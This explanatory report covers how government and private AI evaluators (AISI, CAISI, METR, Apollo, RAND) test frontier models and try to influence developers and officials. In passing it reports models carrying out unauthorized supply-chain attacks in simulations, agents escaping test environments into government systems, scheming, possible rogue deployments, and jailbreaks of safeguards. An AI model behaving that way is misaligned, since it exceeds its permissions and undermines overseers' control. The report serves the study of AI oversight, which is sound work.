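# How public AI evaluations are meant to change what companies and governments do

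## What public AI evaluators do and whom they try to influence

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or how well its developer can stop it from causing harm. The models discussed here are general-purpose systems such as OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. They write text and code, and increasingly work as agents that plan and carry out many steps on a computer to reach a given goal, with little supervision. The companies that build these models evaluate them, but because they also sell them, they are not impartial judges of whether the models are dangerous. Governments have also run evaluations since November 2023, when Britain founded the AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute (AISI).

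Public-sector evaluation here means the testing of AI models by government bodies or on their behalf. For example, a government institute might test a new model before release to learn what anyone, including criminals, could do with it and what the model might do unasked. Public bodies also assess the AI tools they use in their own services, as when a council checks whether a chatbot answers housing questions correctly, but that is a separate activity, concerned with one tool in one job.

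### Three kinds of test

Capability evaluations measure how well an AI model performs when it is instructed to do its best. Propensity evaluations measure what the model tends to do when it is free to choose and nobody appears to be watching. Safeguard evaluations measure how long it takes an expert hired to defeat the model's safeguards to succeed.

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do when the testers push it to do its best. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, limit the term to tests of what a system can and cannot do, excluding studies of its effects after deployment. They note that developers and regulators use the results to judge whether a system is safe to deploy, while firms thinking of adopting it want to know which tasks it could take over. Hacking is a typical subject. The models tested by the UK's AI Security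 Institute (AISI) went from under 9% success on apprentice-level cyber tasks in 2023 to around 50% in 2025, according to the government's December 2025 press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. A high score is fairly solid evidence of what a model can do, but a low score is weaker evidence because the testers may have failed to draw the ability out.

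A propensity evaluation tests what a model tends to do under given conditions. In September 2026 the AI Security Institute reported on simulations in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorized supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack tampers with software or services that other people rely on. A model may behave better or worse in a simulation than in real use, so the comparison between models is more informative than the raw rate.

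A safeguard is a measure meant to stop a model or its users from causing harm, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, or monitoring accounts. Evaluators test safeguards by attacking them. AISI's testers look for a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules. The UK government reported that finding one took them minutes for one generation of models and several hours for a later one, roughly a forty-fold increase. Every system they tested was still vulnerable to some form of attack.

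Readers need to consider the three kinds of result together, because a model that can plan a break-in is less worrying if its safeguards work and more worrying if it tends to break in without being asked.

In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024), the AI Security Institute (AISI) describes several methods its testers use. Automated question sets are quick to run, and a second model grades the answers. Agent tasks are often "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model must find hidden text on a target computer. In red-teaming, experts try to get dangerous help out of the model. An uplift study is an experiment that compares how well people do a task with and without a model's help. Because time before a launch is short, the institute planned to test in tiers, starting with a light automated round that would take one to two weeks, including the write-up. Worrying results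 would lead to another week or two of hands-on testing. A large jump in capability would lead to several weeks of full red-teaming and perhaps an uplift study. The testers said they did not know how far light tests could stand in for more intensive ones, and that they were still a long way from being able to claim they were finding the upper limit of a model's abilities.

### The British and American institutes

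AISI grew out of the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Its founding document, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, gave it the mission "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. It was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The minister responsible told MPs that the team worked on serious risks with security implications, such as help with chemical and biological weapons, and not on free speech or deciding what counts as bias (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

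The AI Security Institute has a large technical team by government standards. In mid-2026 it reported more than 100 technical staff and funding of £66 million a year. It studies cyber misuse, safeguards, and whether models can do AI research on their own, copy themselves or manipulate people. It had tested over 30 models by October 2025, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It also gives away Inspect, the software it uses to run its tests, which other governments and some developers use. In July 2026 the Prime Minister moved the institute from the science department to the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026).

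AISI can neither compel a developer to hand over a model nor block a release. In *Our First Year*, Ilott and Leung, then its director and chief technology officer, wrote that its tests are not "government safety certificates", that it never endorses a model as safe, and that it cannot publish all its results because many contain sensitive material. Its access to models depends on the goodwill of both the companies and the US government. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked American developers to keep new models from AISI until US agencies had reviewed them. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, access returned after 17 days.

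The American counterpart has had three names. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. In June 2025, according to NIST, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*. By October the centre's name had changed to match. Most of its published work carries the name CAISI.

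NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre's current remit. Its staff make voluntary agreements with developers and test models for risks to national security, chiefly in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons. They also compare American systems with those of rival countries and look for back doors in the foreign ones. They have published assessments of models including the Chinese DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. The remit gives them no power to hold back a model. However, the centre has a part in the administration's framework for testing advanced systems before deployment, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

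The US centre is also small and, at the end of 2026, unsettled. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (November 2026). It has no permanent head, and in June the administration reportedly told it to stop publishing reports on leading models (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). Former officials told AP that its staff now report informally to the White House. Critics fear that someone in the White House will soften findings to suit the industry. Others expect that being closer to the President will bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money.

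AP contrasts this with how the US government regulates car safety. Federal researchers crash cars into walls, publish the data and prescribe safety standards that manufacturers have to meet. AISI and CAISI run the equivalent of the crash tests and publish some of the data, but neither can impose requirements.

### Companies, private evaluators and politicians

Developers remain the most important audience, because they can act fastest and hold nearly all the information. They report their own test results and safeguards in a system card, usually published with the model. Most large developers also publish a safety framework, which sets out which capabilities call for which safeguards. Developers told MPs in 2026 that they would not release unsafe models. But according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, the evidence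 also showed that companies set different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their systems meet them.

METR and Apollo Research are private evaluators that have tested models for leading developers before release. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, is best known for measuring the length of tasks an AI agent can finish on its own, in the hours the work would take a human. Apollo Research, in London, specialises in testing whether a model will hide its aims or actions from the people who oversee it. Private groups like these and the public institutes are called third-party evaluators because they are outside the company that built the model. Private groups can move quickly and hire without civil-service rules, but they have no public authority, and AP points out that the companies can limit their access and do without their evaluations.

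Public evaluators also try to influence people who hold public power, and they can reach the top of a government. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham warned MPs that AI development might soon need little or no human involvement. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he drew on conversations with AISI and the heads of AI companies. He had AISI publish its briefing letter to him and announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair. Outsiders cannot tell how much AISI's evidence influenced him compared with what the company heads told him.

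Legislators have had more difficulty getting access to AISI. In September 2026 the Commons Business and Trade Committee (2026) wrote to AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, to complain that it had requested a meeting almost two months earlier and had only just received a reply, which offered a date when members would be away. The MPs needed the evidence for an inquiry that was about to conclude.

### Decisions that a result could change

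Test results could bear on seven sorts of decision.

| Decision | Who takes it | What a result could change |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Developer | Whether to continue, alter or pause the training of a model |
| Safeguards | Developer | Which refusals, filters and monitoring to add, and how strong to make them |
| Timing and breadth of release | Developer, at times under government pressure | Whether to delay, and whether to offer the model to everyone, to vetted customers or as a free download |
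| Internal use | Developer | What staff and AI agents inside the company may do with an unreleased model |
| Guidance | Government agencies | Which voluntary practices they recommend |
| Procurement | Public bodies that buy AI | Which models they buy, and on what terms |
| Law | Ministers and legislators | Which duties and penalties apply, and who can enforce them |

Evaluation results can affect safeguards most directly. A tester finds an attack and tells the company, whose engineers try to block it before launch. Whether to release a model is a bigger decision, especially if the developer lets people download it, because nobody can recall the copies. Training and internal use used to get less attention than release, but they get more now because a model can do damage before any customer uses it. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report published in November by MPs on the Business, Innovation,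 Science and Trade Committee, cites agents that broke out of test environments and got into government systems.

The easiest response for a government is to issue guidance. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which NIST's CAISI issued in October 2026 with two US security agencies, NSA and CISA, sets out ten voluntary practices for companies whose agents take serious actions that nobody told them to take. The practices begin with technical controls and end with public reporting. Procurement gives a government more leverage because, as a customer, it can refuse to buy. NIST lists an agreement under which CAISI supports evaluation during procurement for USAi, a federal AI platform.

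Laws have the widest reach but take the longest to pass. The MPs want a new regulator, separate from AISI, that could pause high-risk training and prohibit deployment, with AISI supplying technical evidence. Nation.Cymru's *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* reports that the Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, replied in December 2026 that Britain might lose access to the models if it forced companies to have them tested.

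### Why evaluators need a theory of change

In all but one row of the table, someone other than the evaluator makes the decision. The exception is guidance, which CAISI can help write, though companies still choose whether to follow it. A test therefore has an effect only if someone acts on it. A theory of change explains, step by step, how an activity will produce a result and states the assumption behind each step. Charities and aid agencies have long written them for much the same reason, since they can easily count the wells they dig and forget to check whether anyone drinks the water.

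Suppose AISI's testers find a jailbreak in a model two weeks before its launch. They send the details to the developer, whose engineers strengthen the filters, and fewer criminals get help from the released model. This outcome requires that the developer gave access early enough, that its engineers could reproduce the attack, that managers would delay the launch for a fix if necessary, and that the fix also works against attacks not in the report. If any of these conditions isn't met, the public is no safer, even though the testers did good work.

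If the testers instead want a minister to spend more on protecting hospitals from AI-assisted hacking, they need to show a trend over several models, compare the models with human hackers and write a page in plain English. They have months to do this. The technical details that were the point of the report to the developer are useless to the minister and dangerous to publish. An evaluator who has not decided whether to influence the developer or the minister will probably produce a report somewhere in between that serves neither.

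The AI Security Institute (AISI) gives its purposes as checking companies' claims, helping developers improve their safeguards, advancing the science of testing and keeping governments prepared. In another AISI account, Ilott and Leung wrote that results give governments a basis to decide "if, when and how to intervene". But the UK government said AISI's 2025 report on trends in AI capabilities was not meant to make policy recommendations. Leaving them out protects the institute's standing as a neutral technical body. It also relies on somebody else in government to decide what to do about the results, and a theory of change would have to identify who that is.

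A body founded to minimise surprise needs to get its results to the people who would otherwise be surprised. There is some case for doing research without first naming who will use it, since nobody in 2023 could have listed the decisions of 2026, but the results still have to reach those people once they are known.

The most important assumption to write down is what will happen when a public evaluator and a company disagree. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee observed that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when the public evaluator's assessment of a model differs from the company's. If AISI's testers think a model's safeguards are too weak but its developer thinks they are good enough, the developer can still release the model.

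## The steps from a test result to a changed decision

### Writing the steps down

*Theory of Change*, a guide from the research nonprofit Innovations for Poverty Action, describes a sequence that usually runs from activities to outputs, outcomes and impact. For an AI evaluation, the activity is the test, the output is the report, the outcome is a changed decision, and the impact is prevented harm. Evaluators can write a theory of change backwards, starting from the decision they hope to influence and ending with the test.

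Suppose a public evaluator wants to know whether a new model can break into a water company's control systems. If it can, the evaluator hopes the developer will offer the model only to vetted customers. The steps from the test result to that decision might be as follows, starting with the last.

| Step | Assumption behind it | How to check it beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer criminals can attack water systems | They cannot get the same help from another model | Run the same tasks on rival and downloadable models |
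| The developer's head of product restricts the model to vetted customers | She will accept the lost sales | Ask her what result would persuade her |
| The developer's security team tells her the danger is real | The test network is enough like a real water plant | Have water engineers look at it |
| The evaluator reports the break-in to the security team | The report arrives before the company settles its launch plans | Get the launch timetable |
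| The testers get the model to break in, if it can | They have enough time and a version that doesn't refuse | Agree access in writing |

The UK government's *Test and Learn*, guidance for officials trying out policies, recommends starting with the assumptions that are most uncertain or risky. Here that probably means the assumption in the top row. If criminals can download an equally capable model, restricting this one hardly helps, however good the test was. The government's manual on evaluating policy, the *Magenta Book*, also includes "Are its assumptions valid?" as a question to ask before an intervention begins.

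Evaluators should also write down how their work could do harm. BetterEvaluation, a source of guidance on evaluation methods, calls this a negative theory of change. In the water example, criminals could use a published result to choose a model. A failed break-in could reassure the developer so much that it drops its own checks.

### What Apollo, AISI and METR expect to happen

Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023) is the fullest published account of how AI evaluation is supposed to work. Apollo's definition of "auditing" includes testing models, and can also include examining a company's training plans, release plans, security and governance. Apollo wrote most about model testing, which it expected to reduce risk in several ways.

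Evaluations can change decisions directly by catching dangerous systems. If testers find that a model deceives people or could do serious damage, the developer can keep it off the internet and away from the public. Apollo pointed out that testers don't have to catch every dangerous model to be useful, since catching some of them lowers the risk.

Testing should also help research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. A company that lacks good tests might release a misaligned model without realizing it, and if the model were powerful enough, there might be no chance to correct the mistake. Good tests let researchers try a training method, check whether the model still deceives people, and try again. Apollo called this turning alignment from a "one-shot" problem into a "many-shot" one.

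Test results can also affect governance. A demonstration that a model hacks better than any human, or manipulates its users out of large sums of money, might convince politicians when a theoretical argument would not. They might then require safety measures or slow AI development. Companies that expect an audit may also take more care beforehand. Auditors would then have an effect even if they found nothing, though that effect would be very hard to measure.

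Apollo listed eight assumptions and warned that if they were wrong, auditing might be a poor use of people and time. Two of them are that regulations require external, independent audits and that they require action after a worrying result. Apollo wrote that "there is not much point in doing audits" if the recommendations don't lead to anything that improves safety.

The other six assumptions are about technology and cost:

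- Researchers can solve alignment by studying and fixing the present kind of AI system, with no sudden jump to models that fool every test at once.
- Audits are not too slow or expensive.
- Developers can keep a model contained during training, before anyone has audited it.
- Only a few organizations can build the most powerful models, so auditors can keep up with them.
- Researchers make progress in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, because tests of behaviour alone cannot give strong guarantees.
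- Developers do not train their models to pass the audits.

The containment assumption has become harder to defend. METR's *Updates*, the nonprofit's dated list of publications, includes a January 2025 piece on why models can be dangerous before public deployment and why testing them just before release therefore doesn't adequately manage the risk. By November 2026, British MPs were citing agents that had escaped from test environments.

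Apollo hoped that evaluations would help bring about regulation, but also assumed that evaluations would need regulation to work. Both can be true if early demonstrations persuade legislators to pass rules that give later results some legal force. But a demonstration only has to be vivid and work once, which is not enough for a test that decides whether a company may sell a product. That test has to produce the same result every time and withstand challenges from the company's lawyers.

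AISI's stated aims depend less on compulsion. Its *Our Research Agenda* lists three "routes to impact". Under "state awareness", AISI staff share findings with decision-makers in the British and American governments, among others, to help them choose well-targeted policies. Under "international protocols", staff turn findings into standards and try to get developers and governments to agree on them. As an "independent technical partner to labs", they test models and pass on fixes that work.

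In AISI's founding document, the UK government argued that governments can develop effective policy on AI only if they understand the technology better. Better understanding is surely necessary, but a minister can understand a risk and still leave it alone because acting would be expensive or would annoy an ally. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) also doesn't explain how understanding would lead to action. In it, officials promised to use AISI's findings to "inform policy decisions" and help companies make "risk-aware deployment decisions", but they didn't name a decision or anyone who would make it.

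METR publishes its research for a wider audience, so that "the public, governments, and companies can make informed decisions" about AI agents that their developers might lose control of. METR's staff worry that decision-makers won't see the danger coming, or that some will see it and fail to coordinate. Early warnings help with the first problem, but they do much less for a company that already believes the warning and expects its rivals to carry on. To address the second problem, METR wants ways to verify what developers are doing to reduce risk, which might give rivals some reason to trust each other.

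### Four routes to a decision

A test result can influence a decision through a private report to the developer, a briefing for officials, publication, or a law that sets the consequences of a result in advance. Each route differs in who must be convinced and what they must believe.

For a private report to lead to a fix, the developer's engineers must believe the finding, and a manager must believe that a fix is worth the time and money. Making the fix then takes a lot of work. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) describes this work at Anthropic, where Karnofsky advises on the company's safety framework. To make the company's models resist jailbreaks aimed at chemical and biological weapons, staff had to build filters into the live product and keep them cheap to run. They also had to deal with customers whose harmless requests the filters blocked, rule on requests for exemptions,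 and get partner companies to run the same filters. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have managed this without a written policy that made it a company goal, though he is not a neutral source, because he helped design such frameworks.

Private reports are fast and can contain details that would be dangerous to publish, but if the company ignores one, nobody else finds out. METR's early work had this problem. According to *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR ran its pilot tests of GPT-4 and Claude under non-disclosure agreements. It had no right to tell anyone outside the companies what it found, and there was no formal expectation that the findings would inform release decisions. METR asked people not to call these tests audits. It has since become more open about follow-up. In October 2025 it published its recommendations on OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss, a downloadable model, and what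 OpenAI did in response.

A briefing works only if officials believe the result is sound and bears on something they control. A health minister can't delay the launch of a model but can pay for closer checks on who orders dangerous pathogens. Officials can see secret material and combine it with intelligence about actual attackers, which no company or charity can do. But outsiders can't easily tell whether a briefing had any effect, and a government can keep a warning quiet and not act on it, just as a company can. Legislators must also believe that existing law doesn't deal with the problem, and then they need a majority. In September 2026, METR's president, Chris Painter, gave the US Senate written testimony on an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and on how to anticipate similar incidents.

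Publishing a result makes it available to people the evaluator didn't choose. For publication to work as intended, journalists, customers or voters must believe the result and then put pressure on someone who can act. But people may also use the result for other purposes. A widely cited graph from METR shows AI systems completing longer and longer tasks. *Measuring is not enough anymore*, a 2026 essay by someone who had built one of METR's test tasks, asks whose decisions the graph has informed. Investors' decisions are one example. In January 2026, two partners at the venture capital firm Sequoia cited the trend as the one exponential curve to bet on. The essay concludes that measuring general capabilities probably speeds up AI development and helps companies and investors more than the public.

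The evidence for this is thin. A few prominent articles don't establish that investors put in money they would otherwise have kept, and the essay concedes that governments seem to have learned from the graph too. Still, before publishing any result, it is worth asking whose decisions it will inform. The essay is more favorable to tests that imply a particular improvement. If testers measure how easily people can monitor a model, for example, a developer whose model scores badly knows to make it easier to monitor.

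Readers also disagree about what a result means. In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, Leicht compares evaluation results to the drawing that looks like a duck to some people and a rabbit to others. When testers report that a model schemed under certain conditions, people who were already worried focus on the scheming, while others say it was expected because the testers set the model up to scheme. Leicht suggests measuring what models tend to do without being pushed, and explaining how much harm a capability would add in practice.

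With a legal trigger, nobody has to persuade the developer that a result calls for action, because the developer only has to expect enforcement. A regulator, and perhaps a judge, must still believe that the result meets the law's definition. Legislators are harder to persuade, because they have to believe in the danger before they see the result and describe it precisely enough to put into law. Leicht doubts that they could agree on a threshold for scheming, for much the same reason that readers disagree about published results.

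Evaluators can report to companies privately and also publish their findings. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and a good deal of confidential information. METR wrote a private report for each company. After the companies approved which confidential facts it could disclose, METR wrote a public report that they had no right to veto. METR concluded that agents inside these companies could plausibly start small "rogue deployments" (groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission), but could not make them hard to shut down. The companies could have silently dropped out partway through, however, so the public report still depended on their continued participation.

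### Multiplying the steps

A rough calculation with invented numbers helps to find the weakest step. Suppose a model has a dangerous flaw, and evaluators have an 80% chance of getting adequate access in time. If they get it, they have a 60% chance of finding the flaw. If they find it, there is a 50% chance that the people in charge believe them, and if those people believe them, a 30% chance that they act. Multiplying the four gives about a 7% chance that the flaw leads to action, even though each step has at least a 30% chance of success.

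| Change | Calculation | Chance of a fix |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.3 | 0.072 |
| Raise detection from 0.6 to 0.9 | 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.3 | 0.108 |
| Double action from 0.3 to 0.6 | 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6 | 0.144 |
| Add a second route as good as the first | 0.8 × 0.6 × (1 − 0.85²) | 0.133 |

Raising detection from 0.6 to 0.9 would be a major advance in testing, and it would increase the total by half. Doubling the chance of action from 0.3 to 0.6 would double the total, even though action would still fail four times in ten. Action has the most room to improve because its probability is the lowest. It could more than triple, while access, at 0.8, could rise by at most a quarter.

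The last row covers an evaluator who briefs officials as well as the developer. Each audience has a 0.15 chance of believing the result and acting on it (0.5 × 0.3), so the chance that neither does is 0.85², assuming the two are independent. Briefing officials too helps nearly as much as doubling the chance that the developer acts. But however many audiences the evaluator briefs, the overall chance of action can't exceed 0.48, the chance that the evaluator gets access and finds the flaw.

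Each number is the probability of a step given that the earlier steps have happened. The 0.3 is the chance of action among people who already believe the finding. Suppose an evaluator replaced it with 0.15, the rate at which companies act on outside reports in general. That rate already includes companies that didn't believe the reports, so using it would count disbelief twice and halve the final estimate.

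The steps also affect each other. Better tests may turn up subtler flaws, which managers find less convincing. If detection rises to 0.9 but belief falls to a third, the overall chance of a changed decision is back at about 0.07 despite the extra testing.

Finally, the evaluator has to subtract what the developer would have done anyway. If the developer's own staff would have found and fixed the flaw in a third of the cases in which every step succeeds, the evaluation's contribution is 0.048. This overlap may be largest where outside evaluators seem most successful, because a company that takes their warnings seriously probably looks hard for flaws itself. Apollo Research worried that companies would do less safety work if they could rely on auditors to catch problems. If they did, the evaluation's contribution could be negative.

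Testers may not know any of these probabilities, but they can still learn from guessing. If they are fairly sure about access but think belief could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8, the overall probability could range from 0.03 to 0.12, and an afternoon asking managers what would convince them is more useful than another week of testing. The best step to work on also depends on how easily testers can improve each one, so it isn't always the weakest. They can improve detection themselves, but improving action may require legislation. Even a 7% chance of preventing a catastrophe could justify the work.

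### Do evaluations need rules that don't exist?

An adviser to ControlAI, a group that campaigns against the development of superintelligent AI, has made the strongest case against the whole approach. Apollo assumed rules that require outside audits and action on the results. The adviser replies that no such rules exist, so no one is required to act on evaluation results, and that evaluations take up people and money that could have gone into getting the rules passed.

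The adviser also objects to who bears the burden of proof. Leading experts have warned that AI could cause human extinction, and they disagree widely about how likely that is. The adviser therefore thinks companies should have to prove that their work is safe before they continue. Instead, in the adviser's view, evaluators have helped to establish a system in which companies continue until an outsider shows that a particular model is dangerous.

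The claim that there are no rules is out of date, since the EU, California and New York, among others, have passed laws on advanced AI. The code of practice under the EU's law also provides for outside evaluation. But these changes satisfy Apollo's assumption about audits better than its assumption about action. Much of the new law requires companies to assess risks, publish their policies and report incidents, but it contains less about what must happen after a bad test result.

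Evaluations don't always need a law behind them to change what a company does. An engineer who receives a working jailbreak can block it the same day without anybody's permission. But voluntary arrangements can't be relied on to make a company accept a large loss, such as a long delay to its main product.

Defenders say that evaluators helped bring about the new laws. Evaluators certainly argued for rules. In March 2025 METR advised the US government to prepare for mandatory reporting of large training runs, outside oversight of companies' safety plans, and stronger security for more capable models. METR also gives technical help to the European AI Office. But this doesn't show that legislators would have done less without the evaluators.

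It is just as hard to show that evaluations drew effort away from campaigning. Evaluations attract enough money for this to matter, and METR alone raised commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026. But donors who like measurement might not have funded lobbying instead, and people who are good at building test environments may not be good at persuading legislators.

A working evaluator makes a mandate easier to pass. Legislators can order companies to submit to existing tests, which is simpler than creating an agency and relying on it to develop tests. Company safety frameworks were also partly intended to lead to regulation. Karnofsky writes that he hoped voluntary practices would become a floor for regulation if politicians cared about AI risk, and accepted that these practices might be the best available if politicians didn't.

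Leicht warns that every time a company publishes an alarming result and releases the model anyway, people get more used to doing nothing. If no disaster follows, opponents of regulation can say that the evaluators were worried last time too. Leicht proposes ending each evaluation with a recommendation, anywhere from "don't release this at all" to "release this with no limitations", and stating whether the result is a worry about this model or about where the technology is heading. A separate body could make the recommendation, which would suit an institute like AISI that prefers to stay out of policy. The recommendations would at least create a record of which evaluators were ignored and which raised false alarms.

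Evaluators did not decide who bears the burden of proof. In most countries a company may sell a new product unless a law forbids it, so people who want a restriction have to make the case for one. Governments can reverse this. American drug makers have had to show that new medicines are safe since 1938 and that they work since 1962, and both laws followed public disasters. But a drug company can meet its burden by running a trial, whereas Apollo conceded that tests of a model's behaviour can at best prove that a dangerous capability is present, never that it is absent. If companies had to prove safety "beyond a shadow of doubt", as the ControlAI adviser wants, no existing test would let them do it and development would stop, which the adviser would welcome. So the disagreement is about whether to halt AI development, which better evaluations won't settle.

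The objection still holds for inconclusive results, which may be the most common kind. In May 2025 Anthropic switched on stronger protections because its staff could no longer make a good enough case that the risk from a model was low. More than nine months later, after extensive work that included a large randomized trial, they still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky calls this the "grey zone" and thinks he and others underestimated it when they designed the first frameworks. He expects it to last a long time.

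When test results are inconclusive, the decision depends on whether the company's rule is to release a model unless someone shows that it is dangerous or to wait until someone shows that it is safe. Anthropic's framework required evidence of safety for that decision, which is why the company applied the protections without proof that the model was dangerous. Most theories of change for evaluation describe what should happen when testers find something alarming. They also need to cover what happens when testers can't tell, including who decides and what the company may do with the model in the meantime.

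## Choosing a test that a decision-maker can act on

### Starting from the decision

Before building a test, evaluators at RAND, an American think tank, ask whether officials would care if a model had the capability in question, and whether those officials could do anything about it. In *Policy-Oriented AI Evaluations*, a talk on RAND's methods, Wei (2025) gave export controls and the Biological Weapons Convention as examples of policy tools that officials already have. An evaluator can also propose a new one. This approach sometimes means testing a capability that bears on officials' current work instead of a more worrying one.

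Suppose a health minister is deciding whether to pay for stricter checks on people who order synthetic DNA. She already worries about engineered viruses and can fund the checks, so the answer to both of RAND's questions is yes. She needs to know whether AI models increase the number of people who could make a virus. A model's score on a virology exam is poor evidence of that, and an uplift study of untrained people doing laboratory work is much better. The evaluator should also ask her how large an effect would change her mind, since a study big enough to detect a tenfold increase may be too small to detect a doubling.

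Asking what officials care about can push evaluators toward whatever sounds most frightening. Leicht argues that journalists, social media users and company founders already push them that way. A model that does something alarming in 1% of attempts makes nearly as good a headline as one that does it in half, so evaluators get little credit for measuring the rate. Developers also benefit from frightening results, because a model that is dangerously good at hacking is also an impressive product. They can give access to the testers they prefer and feature these results in their system cards. Leicht fears that evaluators will come to look like part of the companies' publicity.

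Leicht doesn't count what evaluators have published, so the size of this bias is unknown. Asking whether officials can do anything about a threat helps correct the bias, because people who have to plan for a threat usually need the dull details. A minister budgeting for hospital security wants to know how often an attack works and what it costs the attacker.

### RAND's ladder of methods

RAND's evaluators arrange their methods on a ladder, with more realistic tests taking more money, time and expertise. Wei's ladder covers cost and realism, while the decisions in the last column below are inferred from what each method can measure.

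| Method | Cost | Realism | Decision it can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions: the model picks an answer | Lowest, since software does the marking | Lowest | Whether to test the model further |
| Open-ended questions: the model writes its own answer | Low, but somebody or some model has to mark the answers | Low, because real work is rarely a single question | Which topics a developer's filters should cover |
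| Long tasks: the model works through many steps towards a goal | From under $100 to tens of thousands of dollars for one project | Fairly high | Whether to restrict a release or warn likely victims |
| Uplift studies: people attempt a task with and without the model | Highest, up to about $2 million and a year's work | Highest | Whether to pay for or require expensive protections |

Biology question sets could once support a bigger decision than they can now. When models knew less biology than experts did, a developer could use a low score to argue that its model was unlikely to give a novice a virologist's skills. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a METR essay on biology trials (2026). A high score doesn't show whether the model would help anyone in a laboratory, so evaluators can now use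 it mainly as a reason to run a more realistic test.

The ladder also reflects the cost of running a test more accurately than the cost of building one. The METR essay puts the cost of building two well-known biology question sets at $0.4 million and $2.9 million, compared with $1.9 million for a large laboratory trial. Evaluators can rerun the questions on each new model at little cost, whereas a trial needs new participants. But models tend to overtake experts on a new question set within months, after which the set is much less useful for ruling out danger.

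Long tasks can give officials an early warning. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026), Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues asked an agent to write a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. The agent succeeded, though a human had to help once when it lost track of where some login details were. The project cost about $1,000. Developing the app cost $25, and nearly all the rest went on checking whether Apple had finished its review. The researchers told Apple about the result four weeks before publishing it, because people might soon use agents to flood app stores with submissions.

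Apple could act on a single success because it only needed to know that such a thing was possible. A government buyer choosing between two models would learn almost nothing from one attempt by each, because chance could easily explain any difference. When evaluators can afford enough attempts, Kapoor and colleagues recommend reporting the success rate for a given budget.

Uplift studies are the only method on the ladder that measures what people achieve. Few researchers had run one in a working laboratory before 2025, and most of those studies were small or short. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), Los Alamos National Laboratory employees who had never done laboratory biology tried to get bacteria to produce a particular peptide.

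### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest such trial so far, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They tested whether AI models help people with almost no laboratory experience do the kind of work involved in building a virus from its genetic sequence. They used harmless materials and split the work into separate tasks.

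The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. In one, 77 people could use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The other 76 had only the internet. Over eight weeks, everyone had 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory. They got safety training and a description of each goal, but had to work out the methods themselves and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

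The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles. Hong and colleagues also recorded success on individual tasks and how far each person got through the steps.

Four novices with models (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five without them (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, which is roughly the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well. If 6.6% of novices succeed without a model, the true rate with one could be from about 1.6% to 17%. So the trial is consistent with models lowering the success rate and also with models more than doubling it.

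The range is wide because so few people succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. If the health minister would pay for DNA checks when models double the success rate, a trial of this size would probably miss that effect. By the standard formula, an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% requires roughly 250 people in each group, more than three times as many as took part.

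The other measures favoured the models slightly. In the cell-growing task, 69% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. People with models also succeeded about six days sooner. Across four tasks, the researchers tracked 22 steps, and the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. The researchers also combined the tasks in a statistical model, which estimated that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than the main outcome, but it suggests that any help was modest.

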